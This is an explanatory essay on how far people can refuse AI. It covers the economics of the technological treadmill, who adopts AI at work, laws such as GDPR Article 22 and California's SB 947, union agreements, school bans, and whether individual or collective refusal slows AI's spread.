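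Listeners on the music service Deezer can filter out fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), and on peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. It also labels them and leaves them out of recommendations. They account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, so the filter removes little that people were listening to. It also saves listeners from having to recognise AI music themselves, which most can't do reliably. But musicians still have to compete with AI music for the attention of everyone who leaves the filter off.

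Students who don't use AI can also get into trouble because others do. Some teachers check essays with software meant to detect AI-written text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven such programs on 91 essays by people taking an English exam. On average, the programs wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written. Newer detectors may be more accurate, but a wrongly accused student still has no easy way to prove they didn't use AI.

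### The technological treadmill

Competition can make refusing a technology expensive even when nobody orders people to adopt it. The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described this process in 1958 as a treadmill, where farmers must keep adopting new methods just to stay in business.

Suppose every farm grows 1,000 bushels of corn a year at a cost of $3,500 and sells them for $4 each. A new seed raises the harvest by 10 percent and costs an extra $100. One farm is too small to affect the market price, so the first farmer to switch earns more. If almost every farm switches, there is about 10 percent more corn to sell. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so the price might fall to $3.30.

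| Yearly profit of one farm | Keeps the old seed | Switches to the new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Few other farms have switched | $500 | $800 |
| Nearly all other farms have switched | −$200 | $30 |

Each farmer does better by adopting a new technology, whatever the others do, but farmers as a group would earn more if nobody adopted it. Consumers get most of the benefit through lower prices. Fulton (2005) writes in *Farmers as Price Takers* that late adopters typically have to leave farming, and that American corn prices fell by an average of 1.8 percent a year after inflation between 1913 and 2004.

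Godden (1986), in *Agricultural Product Prices and Farm Technological Change*, disputes the idea that falling prices make farmers adopt new technology. Investing in a better harvest pays less when each bushel sells for less. The example supports this, because switching adds $300 to a farm's profit at the old price but only $230 at the new one. Godden argues that Cochrane ignored the cost of adopting new technology and changes in the prices of other inputs. In postwar Britain, farm machinery became cheaper relative to labour and land, which gave farmers a reason to buy it even as they earned less for their crops. His criticism weakens Cochrane's explanation of why technology keeps spreading, but a farmer who keeps the old seed still loses money once the others have switched.

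AI puts similar pressure on people who sell work that customers can easily buy elsewhere. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, those in the occupations it affected most, such as writing and editing, got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less than other freelancers. A record of good work didn't protect them. The study covers only the first months after the release, when the models were much weaker than today's.

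The pressure is weaker where customers care who does the work. One bushel of corn is much like another, but a novelist's readers may not accept a cheaper substitute. Lower prices may also attract enough new customers to keep everyone in business, though this seldom happens with corn.

### Who has the most choice?

The people who decide whether an organisation adopts AI are also among those who use it most. Kemp reports that in workplaces that provide AI, 67 percent of leaders use it at least a few times a week, compared with 46 percent of employees who manage nobody. Leaders do more writing and planning, which explains part of the difference. They can also choose which parts of their own job to hand over to AI, while a call-centre worker may have to read out whatever it suggests.

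Adoption also depends on workers' education, age and employer. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, Bick and colleagues found that workers with a university degree were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to use generative AI for work, and workers aged 45 or younger were about 14 points more likely than older ones. In the United States, 53 percent of workers at sites with more than 250 employees used it, compared with 26 percent at sites with fewer than ten. Use was much more common where employers encouraged it and provided the tools.

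Some people want to use AI but can't. Only 47 percent of American employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had adopted AI, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Free chatbots help, but an employer may forbid workers to enter confidential data into them. WIPO's *Technology diffusion in agriculture* warns that uneven access to modern tools could similarly widen the gap between large and small farms. On the treadmill, a farmer who can't afford the new seed loses as much as one who refuses it.

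Young people use AI more than older people do, but that may not protect them from losing work to it. Giella writes that AI-related layoffs are prominent in entry-level jobs made up largely of routine tasks. A graduate who is excellent at using AI may still find that a firm now gives its junior staff's work to AI.

### Did working from home protect the same people?

During the Covid pandemic, people who could work from home had much more control over their exposure to the virus. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used descriptions of each occupation to estimate that 37 percent of American jobs could be done entirely at home. Those jobs accounted for 46 percent of all wages, so they paid about 45 percent more on average than other jobs. In poorer countries, a smaller share of jobs could be done at home.

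During the Covid-19 pandemic, people who had to go to work were more likely to die. Chen and colleagues (2021) compared deaths among working-age Californians from March to October 2020 with the number expected without the pandemic. Deaths were 22 percent higher than expected overall and 39 percent higher among food and agriculture workers. Crowded housing and poorer health may account for part of this difference.

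AI reverses much of this pattern. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft used 200,000 conversations with Copilot to calculate a task exposure score for each occupation. An occupation scores higher if people often ask Copilot for help with its activities, if Copilot usually succeeds, and if Copilot can do a large part of each activity.

| Occupations | Jobs that people can do at home | AI exposure score (0 to 1) |
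|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 100% | 0.30 |
| Business and finance | 88% | 0.24 |
| Office and administrative support | 65% | 0.29 |
| Sales | 28% | 0.32 |
| Doctors, nurses and other health practitioners | 5% | 0.12 |
| Construction | 0% | 0.08 |

The jobs that were safest from the virus mostly have high scores, because people do them on a computer. Sales jobs also have high scores, even though many sales workers had to face customers in person during the pandemic. Much of their work is giving information, which chatbots do well.

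A high exposure score doesn't mean that AI will harm someone. A programmer with a high score may earn more by using AI, whereas catching Covid didn't benefit people. Bick and colleagues also found that such scores explain only part of the variation in AI use. The scores miss some kinds of exposure, too. A warehouse worker may have a low score because AI can't carry boxes, even though software tracks every minute of their shift. The contrast with Covid therefore holds for the tasks AI can do, but not for AI that employers use to manage people.

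### Laws, unions and school bans

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still explain their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

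Companies could easily get around the word "solely" by having a person approve whatever the software recommends, but courts have limited this. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled on the case of several drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after software flagged them for fraud. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Even so, Article 22 works more as a right of appeal than as a right to refuse AI. To use it, people have to know that software made the decision, and the human reviewer may consult the same software.

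California has passed a similar law for workplaces, which takes effect in July 2027. Employers will not be allowed to discipline or fire someone based solely on an automated system. If they rely mainly on such a system, a person will have to check its output against information from outside the system, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). For example, a supervisor might check whether a slow warehouse worker had a broken scanner. SmarterArticles objects that the tracking will continue, and that supervisors may check the software against its own numbers. The requirement for outside information could prevent the second problem, but only if employers give supervisors time to look for that information.

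Unions can win workers stronger rights. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America got Hollywood studios to agree not to require writers to use AI. The agreement covered all the major studios, so none could undercut the others, but it didn't oblige them to commission as many scripts as before. The same year, hotel workers in Las Vegas won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminated their jobs. The severance doesn't let them refuse AI, but it makes replacing them more expensive. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so most have to negotiate alone. Clinicians keep much of their control through licensing laws instead.

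Schools can refuse AI on behalf of their students. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* reports that the two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. These are authority decisions too, and they leave students who want to use AI no choice. They are hard to enforce outside school. When New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, students could still use it at home, and the city reversed the policy about four months later.

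There is some evidence that unrestricted AI harms learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who practised mathematics without AI, those who used an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly, but then did 17 percent worse in an exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. This supports restricting chatbots that do the work for students more than it supports banning every AI tool. A ban could also widen the gap between students whose parents can pay for a good AI tutor at home and those whose parents can't.

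### Does refusal slow the spread of AI?

In the second quarter of 2026, 48 percent of American workers did not use AI in their jobs, according to the Gallup figures in Semafor. In workplaces that provide AI, 43 percent of nonusers are ethically opposed to it. If the same were true of all nonusers, about a fifth of all workers would be refusing on principle. If they all began using AI as much as current users do, the share of workers who use it would rise from 52 to about 73 percent, and the share of working hours it assists would rise from 6.3 to about 8.8 percent. At its recent growth rate, the share of hours will reach that level in less than two years anyway. This estimate probably overstates the effect of principled refusal, because many of these workers also doubt that AI can help with their work.

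Individual refusal does even less to slow the spread of AI where customers can go elsewhere. If 20 of 100 translation agencies refuse to use AI and keep their customers, the other 80 can still adopt it. If the 20 agencies' customers leave for cheaper ones that use AI, those agencies lose their business and AI may still end up doing most of the translation.

People can slow AI much more by refusing it together than by refusing alone, because customers and employers have fewer ways around them. Collective refusal works best when it covers a whole market, as the writers' agreement with the major studios did. But it may leave other people worse off. Viewers may pay more for films, and a student who would have learned more with a good AI tutor has to do without one.
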